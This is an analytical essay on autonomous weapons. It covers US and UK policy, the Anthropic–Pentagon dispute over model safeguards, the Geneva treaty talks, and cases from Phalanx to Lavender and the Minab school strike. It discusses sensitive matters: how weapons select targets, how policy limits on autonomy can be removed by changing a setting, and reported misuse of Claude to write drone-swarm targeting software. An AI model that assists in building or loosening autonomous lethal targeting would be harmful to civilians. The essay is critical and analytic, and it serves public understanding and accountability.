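On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War (the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and ordered annual reviews after that. The update had to ensure that the forces adopt AI systems deliberately and that the systems respect the chain of command. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

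The deadline was 3 September, but there was no public sign of an updated directive by late November. The 2023 version therefore remains the best public guide to American policy. The department could have issued a new directive without publishing it, so an assessor would have to ask the department whether one exists.

Before the deadline, Just Security urged the Pentagon to clarify how tightly it must define a target group and how the policy applies to AI that plans operations as well as guiding weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, goes further and argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. This would close a large gap in the 2023 text, which excludes systems that are not weapons. Under that text, an AI controller could choose a person and send the location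 to a separate missile crew, and the Pentagon could class the missile as semi-autonomous because the crew had formally selected the target.

Congress could set firmer limits, because the department can't waive a statute as easily as its own policy. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but a panel's approval does not make them law.

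### Britain's version of human involvement

Britain's policy is similarly flexible. In its 2022 paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepted that this might mean watching the weapon in real time or only setting its operating limits. A commander who restricts a drone to one valley for one hour could therefore count as involved even if the drone chooses the target.

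The debate has since moved towards giving AI more of the choice. In 2026, the Financial Times reported that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war, according to one line in *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, an article on the Russian news site 72news.ru. That line is too short to show what officials proposed, including the important question of whether the AI would suggest targets to an officer or attack them itself. Neither would necessarily break the 2022 policy, because its wording allows control through limits set in advance. An assessor would need to see the limits set for a particular weapon.

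### When the supplier objects

A company that supplies AI can also limit its use by writing restrictions into the contract, training the model to refuse certain tasks or cutting off access. In early 2026, the Pentagon sought to remove such restrictions by adopting a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, the Arms Control Association reported. Lawful use can include autonomous weapons, since neither the law of war nor the directive bans them as a class.

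Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. According to Bloomberg, the company held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic was already supplying AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran.

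In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The June memorandum then made the Pentagon's position general policy. It directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its principles. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year where national security requires. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the policy as largely a response to the legal battle with Anthropic.

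The memorandum also requires that no company be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. There is a good argument for this. A supplier that switched off a system during a battle could get soldiers killed, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A foreign government might also pressure the company.

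The argument against the rule is that a supplier may know better than its customer how often a model fails. Anthropic's objection was partly about reliability, and the memorandum requires military AI to be reliable. If the company can't withhold the model, the government alone judges whether it is reliable enough. The rule also means that one more group of people can't refuse to take part. Kenneth Roth's argument about Egypt raises a similar concern, since autonomous weapons would replace some of the soldiers who could refuse.

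The military keeps its own ability to stop a system, because the memorandum requires AI to be controllable. The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An assessor should therefore find out who in the chain of command can switch the system off, and how quickly.

Supplier terms were always a limited barrier. The memorandum orders agencies to buy advanced models from several companies, so if one refuses, the work may go to another. A small drone that matches vehicles against a target profile may not need a model like Claude.

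### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could set limits that no single government or company could change. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

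Countries at UN talks agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can regulate, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported.

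Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to go much further and negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots supported the one-year deadline, fearing that armies would otherwise come to depend on the weapons before any rules existed. In a joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the three groups warned of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability.

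The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restricts the rest. Its main concern is that humans lose control over the use of force. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that ICRC legal adviser Georgia Haines also argued that these systems can't understand context as people do, so they are at very high risk of misidentifying a target. A rule against targeting people would be much easier to apply than a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an inspector could check a weapon's target profile. But it would still allow attacks on vehicles with people inside.

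Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants the ban to cover weapons that target people "by design or in practice", according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). That wording might cover a weapon that its maker describes as anti-vehicle but its users mostly aim at drivers.

The United States opposed binding rules and proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines instead. In earlier rounds, American diplomats argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that more precise weapons can spare civilians. This is a serious argument where a machine distinguishes targets better than a soldier, but it is not a reason to oppose a ban on weapons that distinguish them badly or act unpredictably.

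Russia has also argued that existing law is enough. On the first day of the conference it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) offers a simpler motive for both powers, the desire for more freedom to develop these weapons.

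The supporters were a large majority. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, and 98 by the middle of the conference. The figures differ because voting for talks doesn't necessarily mean supporting a binding treaty, and many UN members don't belong to the convention. These majorities weren't enough because the convention works by consensus, so one member can block a decision.

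The new mandate keeps that rule. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The states have agreed to write something but not to be bound by it, so both descriptions are fair. If the experts fail, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't bind them unless they joined it.

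## What autonomous weapons have decided in use

Armed forces were using weapons that select their own targets decades before the Geneva talks began. How much such a weapon decides depends on what its users have settled beforehand. A gun that may fire only at missiles heading for its own ship has few choices to make, while a drone that may attack anyone it finds in a village must choose which people to kill.

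### How people limit a weapon's choice

An autonomous weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape and speed. According to Outlook India's account of the ICRC's definition, the weapon compares these measurements with a target profile that people have set in advance. If the match is close enough, the weapon attacks, so its users describe the kind of target but don't choose the specific one.

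Limiting where and for how long a weapon operates reduces the number of things it could attack by mistake. Suppose a drone hunts for armoured vehicles, and its software wrongly identifies one in every thousand harmless vehicles as a target. If the drone passes n harmless vehicles before it reaches a real target, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.999^n, assuming the errors are independent. That is about 2% for 20 vehicles and about 86% for 2,000. The same drone could therefore be fairly safe over an empty plain but very likely to attack a harmless vehicle over a busy motorway.

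The kind of target matters even more, because a profile can include only what a sensor can measure. Few harmless things fly towards a warship at 1,000 kilometres an hour just above the waves, so speed, height and course are good evidence that something is an anti-ship missile. A sensor can identify an air-defence radar by its transmissions. But a soldier, a farmer and a surrendering soldier have much the same shape and temperature, so a simple profile that matches one of them matches them all. Either the software has to judge who people are and what they are doing, or someone has to assume that everybody in the search area is an enemy.

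A weapon that attacks radars can kill the people operating them, but its software only has to recognise a radar. Its users have already decided that an enemy radar is worth destroying even if its crew die.

### Phalanx, Harpy and a gun on the Korean border

Phalanx is an American gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. The crew switch it to automatic when they expect an attack. When its search radar detects an object, its computer works out whether the object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether it could hit the ship. If the object meets the criteria, a second radar tracks it and the gun fires once it is in range. This radar also follows the outgoing shells so that the computer can correct the aim. The crew can halt the gun, but they have to be quick, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds.

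A ship's crew decide when the ship is in enough danger to switch on its Phalanx gun, and the gun's computer decides which objects to shoot. The computer's errors can hurt people the gun was not aiming at. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. By the usual account, a Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the chaff in automatic mode, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody died, but errors involving the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been far deadlier.

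In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, the roboticist and campaigner Noel Sharkey puts Phalanx just outside the class of fully autonomous weapons because such guns are local and defensive, do not target humans, and start only when people switch them on in an emergency. The Pentagon's directive would class the gun in automatic mode as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The two classifications differ mostly in vocabulary, but Sharkey's claim that such guns do not target humans needs qualifying, because Phalanx can also fire at helicopters with people inside.

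Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, leaves more to the software. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Its crew choose a search area and launch it, usually to clear the way for an air raid. The drone detects radar signals, classifies each as friendly or enemy, and dives at the source of an enemy signal. Sharkey points out that it attacks on the assumption that the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft battery.

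The crew choose an area and a kind of target, and the drone chooses which radar to hit and when. The original Harpy homes in on the radar's signal alone, so it can't detect a clinic next to the radar. Only the crew can protect the clinic, by keeping the drone away. The technology for choosing a target is more than 30 years old and doesn't require modern AI, provided the target emits a signal that the weapon can detect.

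South Korea's SGR-A1 comes closer to deciding which people are threats, because Samsung designed it to guard the border with North Korea against intruders. The sentry gun detects heat and movement with its cameras and alerts soldiers at a command post. It carries a machine gun and can demand a password through a loudspeaker. The army treats anyone who enters the forbidden strip without the password as a likely enemy, so the system doesn't need to judge an intruder's character.

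Reports disagree about whether the gun could fire without an operator. In 2007 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that it had an automatic mode in which it could decide whether to fire, although a Samsung engineer told the magazine that a human should make that decision. When the army tested some of the guns in 2010, a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that they could not fire automatically. Both reports could be true if Samsung removed the mode or the army's version never had it. But if the army had only promised not to use the mode, soldiers could have switched it on. The SGR-A1 may have been able to choose human targets, but there is no known case in which it did.

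### Software that flies the last 500 metres

Both armies in Ukraine have moved towards autonomy because radio jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the usual solution, in which an operator finds and marks a target and software steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

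The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone, hands control to its onboard computer for the last 500 metres to the target, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The operator chooses the target, and the software only decides how to reach it. But at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone takes 18 seconds to fly that far. In that time, a soldier could drop his rifle or a child could run up to a targeted vehicle, and if jamming has cut the link, nobody can call the drone off.

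A headline may call a weapon "autonomous" even when a person decides what it attacks. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* reports on a system that automates 95% of the interception of Shahed attack drones, from launch to destruction. The operator still watches the targets, selects one and gives the command to strike, so the whole decision to attack falls within the remaining 5%.

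Operation Spiderweb left slightly more of the targeting to software. In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. If a drone lost its signal, it could adjust its course, identify and rank targets with its onboard vision, and detonate on impact. People chose the airfields and the groups of aircraft, and the software may have chosen among the aircraft within a group. That fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. An investigator would need to know which drones lost their signal, and when, to tell how much the software chose.

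### Reports that software chose the target

The evidence is much weaker for attacks in which, reportedly, no person selected the final target. Strong evidence would include both the weapon's software and a record of what the weapon did during the attack, but no case in the table has both.

| Case | What people chose | What software may have chosen | Evidence that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | To attack convoys and retreating fighters | Which vehicles or people to hit | Weak |
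| V2U, Ukraine, from 2025 | Probably the area | The object to attack | Moderate for the ability, weak for any one attack |
| Spiderweb, Russia, 2025 | Airfields and target groups | Which aircraft in a group | Moderate for the ability, weak for its use |
| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | A piece of the front line and everything in it | Which soldiers to hit, and when | Weak: one witness with a commercial interest |
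| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A petrol station | Which object to hit there | Fairly strong, but almost all from one side |

In 2021, a UN panel of experts described the previous year's fighting in Libya. It listed the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, among weapons that had pursued convoys and retreating fighters. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data connection to their operators. Many news reports took this to mean that a machine had killed on its own for the first time.

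The panel's report does not establish that a Kargu-2 selected and killed anyone autonomously. It describes what the weapon could do and mentions remotely piloted aircraft in the same passage, but it does not identify anyone killed this way. Even if the weapon had no data link when it struck, an operator could have marked the target before the link was lost. STM, the manufacturer, disputes that the weapon acted autonomously and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes, according to Just Security. STM has good reason to deny responsibility for such a death, but nobody can show that its denial is false without a log or a documented attack.

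The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence calls autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without contact with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Russia has been testing autonomous systems on V2Us and on cheaper Molniya drones around Zaporizhzhia. According to local services, the targets included petrol stations as well as military sites.

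Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, has found that Russian systems can recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity from images. According to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, she cautions that this is not full autonomy at every stage of an operation. Captured V2Us could show that the drone can select a target, but not that it did so in a particular attack, because its crew may have chosen the target before launch.

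### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy made the most direct claim so far that machines had selected and killed people. He said Ukrainian forces had once sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew several kilometres to a designated area, then activated what he called a "Terminator mode", according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026). They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as Tom's Hardware reported. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died.

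If this is accurate, people chose the place, the time and a rule that everyone there was a target, and the software chose which soldiers to attack. It would not have needed a threat score or any understanding of what the soldiers were doing, because the drones only had to find people inside the boundary. A medic, a prisoner or a soldier trying to surrender would also have counted as a target.

The evidence is thin, however. If the drones sent back no video, someone else must have watched the attack or found the bodies, and that person's evidence would matter more than Kokhanovskyy's. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed and puts it around mid-2024. SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

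Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal reports that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting. But he described something those rules now forbid, which would be an odd thing to invent while Ukraine is trying to show that it obeys the law of war. His account is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether an autonomous drone has ever selected and killed a person.

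Others are trying to build such weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a small group of Russian freelancers had used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The software could select targets, including a class called "person", and order a detonation without human involvement, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*. The developers had trained it on battlefield footage to sort targets into friends and enemies, with Russian systems listed as friends.

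Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* reports that the developers ran the software on real circuit boards, but that it is unclear whether anyone tested it in the field. The project is evidence of intent and some technical progress, but not of a machine killing anyone. Even if the software could tell Russian tanks from Ukrainian ones, it might not be able to tell Ukrainian soldiers from civilians.

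### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. Their Russian operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One failed to clear a building beside the station, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

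Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators concluded that software had chosen the drone's final target, probably the station's propane tanks. The New York Times published their findings in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The memory was not encrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the drone was trained to recognise and attack.

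The code is the best of this evidence, because a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need a list of objects to attack. The lack of an antenna is weaker evidence. Rzeczpospolita notes that a drone without one might simply be following a programmed route, as the drones that hit Saudi oil facilities in 2019 apparently did, according to Scientific American. Terrain images could also be used by a drone on a programmed route, because they help it find its way.

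But almost all the people who examined the drones were Ukrainian, and Russia has not publicly confirmed their conclusion. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the device was its product. Meduza notes that the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone also crashed before it reached a target, so investigators have no hit to compare with the code. According to Rzeczpospolita, Bondar considers this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings hold up.

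How much the software decided also depends on the operators' instructions. If it could attack only things at the petrol station, people had picked the target and the software chose which point to hit, whereas it chose the target itself if it would have attacked any propane tank it found on the way. An investigator would need to know how far from the station the operators let it search.

The software did not label any of the three victims a threat in either case. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The drone was searching for gas tanks and killed people it had not selected. The pod in Masdar City could similarly have killed a pedestrian it had not detected. The best-documented killing by a drone that chose its own target therefore did not involve a machine judging a person.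 The Bakhmut test would be closer to such a case, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Weapons that wait for permission

Anduril's Altius drones can coordinate as a swarm, but policy prevents them from attacking on their own. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can intervene. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that in practice the operator must decide whether to attack or abort.

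A limit of this kind is easier to remove than one built into the machine. Suppose a drone can recognise people and detonate its own warhead, but a setting makes it wait for approval. A commander could change that setting on a thousand drones in an afternoon, and the drones would look the same afterwards. If the warhead were instead wired to arm only on a signal from the operator, the commander would need technicians, parts and time, and an inspector could find the altered wiring. A limit that exists only in software falls between the two, because removing it takes an update that someone has to write, test and install.

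Commanders will be most tempted to let drones choose their own targets when the enemy jams their radios, because a drone that needs approval is useless once its operator can't reach it. Ukraine's rules bar fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, but Meduza reports that its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. The tests may have special permission, but that would show how easily a government can make an exception to its own rule.

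Policy limits have a reasonable defence, because commanders can also tighten them quickly and often have good technical reasons to keep them. Just Security mentions hacking, unintended attacks and surroundings the designers did not foresee. Letting the drone choose would not fix any of these problems, so a sensible commander might refuse to order it. But a commander who is losing a battle may accept more mistakes than one who is winning.

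### What to look for in logs, wreckage and orders

The most useful evidence is a log with exact times. If it shows that an operator marked a tank at 14:02:10 and that the link failed five seconds later, the software only steered the drone. But if the link failed at 13:50 and the software first matched the tank at 14:02, the software chose the target. The log should also record which mode the weapon was in, the picture it matched, the other objects it evaluated, and any attempt to call off the attack. An assessor should compare the log with the operator's own records, because someone could have edited either.

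Wreckage can supply some of this if the memory survives. Investigators should look for antennas and for a spool of fibre-optic cable, since an operator can steer a drone through a cable without any radio signal. The computer alone proves little, because a Jetson Orin could navigate, follow a marked target or choose one. Ukraine's military intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. If investigators recover a working drone, they can run its software in a simulation and move the propane tanks to see whether the drone recognises them and follows them or flies to their old coordinates.

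Orders show what people meant the weapon to decide. An assessor should check whether the commander specified a particular object, a place or only a category of target, how large an area the weapon could search, and when its permission to attack expired. The orders should also name whoever allowed the autonomous mode. If they permitted the weapon to attack any vehicle in a valley, the commander left the choice of vehicle to the weapon. If they required an operator's approval and the log records none, either the weapon acted outside its permission or an operator broke the rules.

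Outsiders rarely get all three kinds of evidence. The weapon usually destroys itself, and if the enemy has jammed its signal, it can't send a record back first. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that in such missions nobody can verify what the drones saw or targeted, even afterwards. That is a little too strong, because a drone's memory might survive and show this, but investigators need luck to find one intact. Even a complete copy of the software may not show which setting the crew used that day.

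The people who have the evidence have reasons to be selective with it. A company may exaggerate a drone's autonomy to sell the drone, then play down that autonomy after a death. A government under attack gains from showing that its enemy used autonomous weapons against civilians, while the attacker can avoid blame by saying nothing. News headlines can then leave out the remaining doubt, as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) did with the Zaporizhzhia strike. An army could publish a drone's log to prove that a person chose the target, but the log would also help its enemy learn how the drone finds targets and how to fool it.

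## Whether human approval of machine-chosen targets is a real check

Human approval of a strike protects nobody if the person would have approved any target. Governments that use decision-support systems often answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, which may be true. Logs can be used to check when an officer approved a strike, but not whether she had any chance of noticing that the target was wrong.

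### What a real check needs

Suppose the invented city requires an officer to approve any use of force. The controller sends her a photograph of Joan Pryce, the words "armed robber" and a threat score of 94. The officer needs time to think, but she also needs information from another source, such as a phone call to the detective who is looking for the robber, because the photograph, the label and the score all come from the controller. Her training should have covered the system's errors, such as confusing people who look alike. She must be able to refuse without damaging her career, and her refusal must stop the drone, not pass the request to another officer who might carelessly approve it.

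Adding reviewers, like repeating camera scans, helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose five people each have an even chance of spotting a wrong target. If they check it in unrelated ways, it gets past all five about 3% of the time, but if they all rely on the same database entry, it may get past them half the time.

The city should also record how often officers refuse a flag and compare that with the system's error rate. If one flag in ten is wrong and officers refuse one in a thousand, they miss at least 99% of the system's mistakes.

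### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The best-known allegation that human approval was only nominal comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’*, in which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the army had used software called Lavender to choose people to kill.

By their account, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for similar patterns among the rest of Gaza's population. Suspicious features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones often. The software scored people from 1 to 100, and the army decided how high a score made someone a target. At one point Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

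The officers said staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90% were militants. The army then gave general approval for using the lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the lists, about 3,700 were not militants. But the rate depends on the threshold, which the army moved, and on who counted as a militant. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers.

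Kenneth Roth writes in the essay that Formosa Deportiva republished that the Israeli military conceded the 10% error rate, but in Abraham's article the figure comes from the anonymous officers.

Officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male, according to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024). The sources said the armed groups had no women in those roles, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check would not catch a man who had been wrongly marked. The army didn't require officers to look at the raw intelligence behind a score, and one officer told Abraham he had "zero added-value as a human".

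A separate system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people marked as targets and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families, according to The Conversation. The army found it easier to bomb suspects at home. According to the sources, it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. On several occasions, IMEMC reports, the army bombed a house when the target wasn't there, because officers had not verified his location in real time. Errors about identity and location compound. If a system has the right person nine times in ten, and the right location nine times in ten, about one strike in five will have the wrong person or the wrong place.

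The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, according to International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It describes its software as information tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds this account partly compatible with the officers' account, since in both of them software gathers the data and a person looks at the result. The accounts differ on what the person does next. The military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they say happened in practice, so both could be accurate.

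Outsiders can't settle whether the approvals were a real check. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the sources are unnamed and their claims unverified, and the army has not released the software, the sample behind the 90% figure or any log of approvals. Without those records, nobody outside the army can connect a particular death to a particular score. The accounts of six people with first-hand experience are good evidence that hurried approvals happened, but weaker evidence of how often they happened or of the exact error rate.

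### Maven and the school in Minab

American forces used a different system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said it helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. Maven also uses Anthropic's model Claude, whose military use Anthropic and the Pentagon were already disputing.

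On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) explains how the school stayed on the target list. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

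Reports of the death toll range from about 150 to nearly 200. In March, Iranian officials gave figures between 168 and 180, which had no independent confirmation at the time, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Later accounts mostly give more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. An itemised Iranian count lists 156 dead, of whom 120 were pupils, with three more children presumed dead, which is probably why some reports say 120 children and others 123. Officials had not identified all the remains when the early figures came out, so some victims may have been counted twice, but nobody has published a full reconciliation of the counts. The itemised count is the best available, though the American government has not confirmed any figure.

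AI did not create the original mistake. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the site was already on American lists as a military compound, and that former officials blamed human analysts for failing to notice the changes. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation later described a larger role for AI. Staff entered the site into Maven with its outdated classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why.

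These accounts are consistent. People mislabelled the school, and others missed the error, partly because they thought software was checking for it. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users that the information was outdated, and that people ignored the warnings. If so, the staff received the alert they were relying on and didn't act on it.

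Claude's role is much less clear. According to Albergotti, it scans and summarises documents for Maven. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported early findings that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company doesn't know exactly how the military used its models. He believed the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision, but even if it did, the school was still hit.

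It is also unknown how highly Maven ranked the site, whether planners would have chosen it that day without the software, and how long any reviewer looked at it. The Pentagon's report was nearly complete for months, but officials intended to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, reported that the Pentagon had still not stated the cause by 22 November.

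Whether the attack on the school was legal doesn't depend on how much AI contributed. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. War on the Rocks calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That limit assumes one person reviews every target in sequence during those 24 hours. Several people can work at once, and they can review fixed targets before a war starts, so the total time all reviewers work is a better measure.

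| Time per target | Hours to review 1,000 targets | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | less than 1 |
| 86 seconds | 24 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | about 10 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | about 63 |

At the speed reported in Gaza, one reviewer could approve 1,000 targets in less than an eight-hour shift. If each review took 30 minutes, the same work would take 63 people a full shift. That is a lot of trained staff, but a military that can strike 1,000 places in a day has the resources to provide them. Even the 37,000 names Lavender listed would have taken 100 reviewers only about 23 working days at 30 minutes each. This would have delayed strikes, which a commander under pressure might not accept.

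The Pentagon had cut several teams that worked on preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, according to the Los Angeles Times. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, that reduced the number of targets the team could review in an eight-hour shift from 160 to 16. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because planners hadn't involved them. A review was not mandatory and might not have identified the school, but it would have included a check for civilians nearby.

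Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. If software speeds up target selection and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less scrutiny. The invented city would have the same problem. Reviewers would need 625 eight-hour shifts to spend half an hour on each of the 10,000 false flags from a single scan.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

People failed to check military machines properly long before AI chose targets. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and, with the captain's approval, shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

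The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. A sailor also linked the plane to a military identification code, which investigators thought had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

The display made the error easier to make. The large screens showed where aircraft were but not their altitude, so sailors had to read that from smaller displays and compare successive numbers to see whether a plane was climbing. But the numbers were correct. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew understood them.

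During the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission and killed its two crew. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment also wasn't working, so it didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself.

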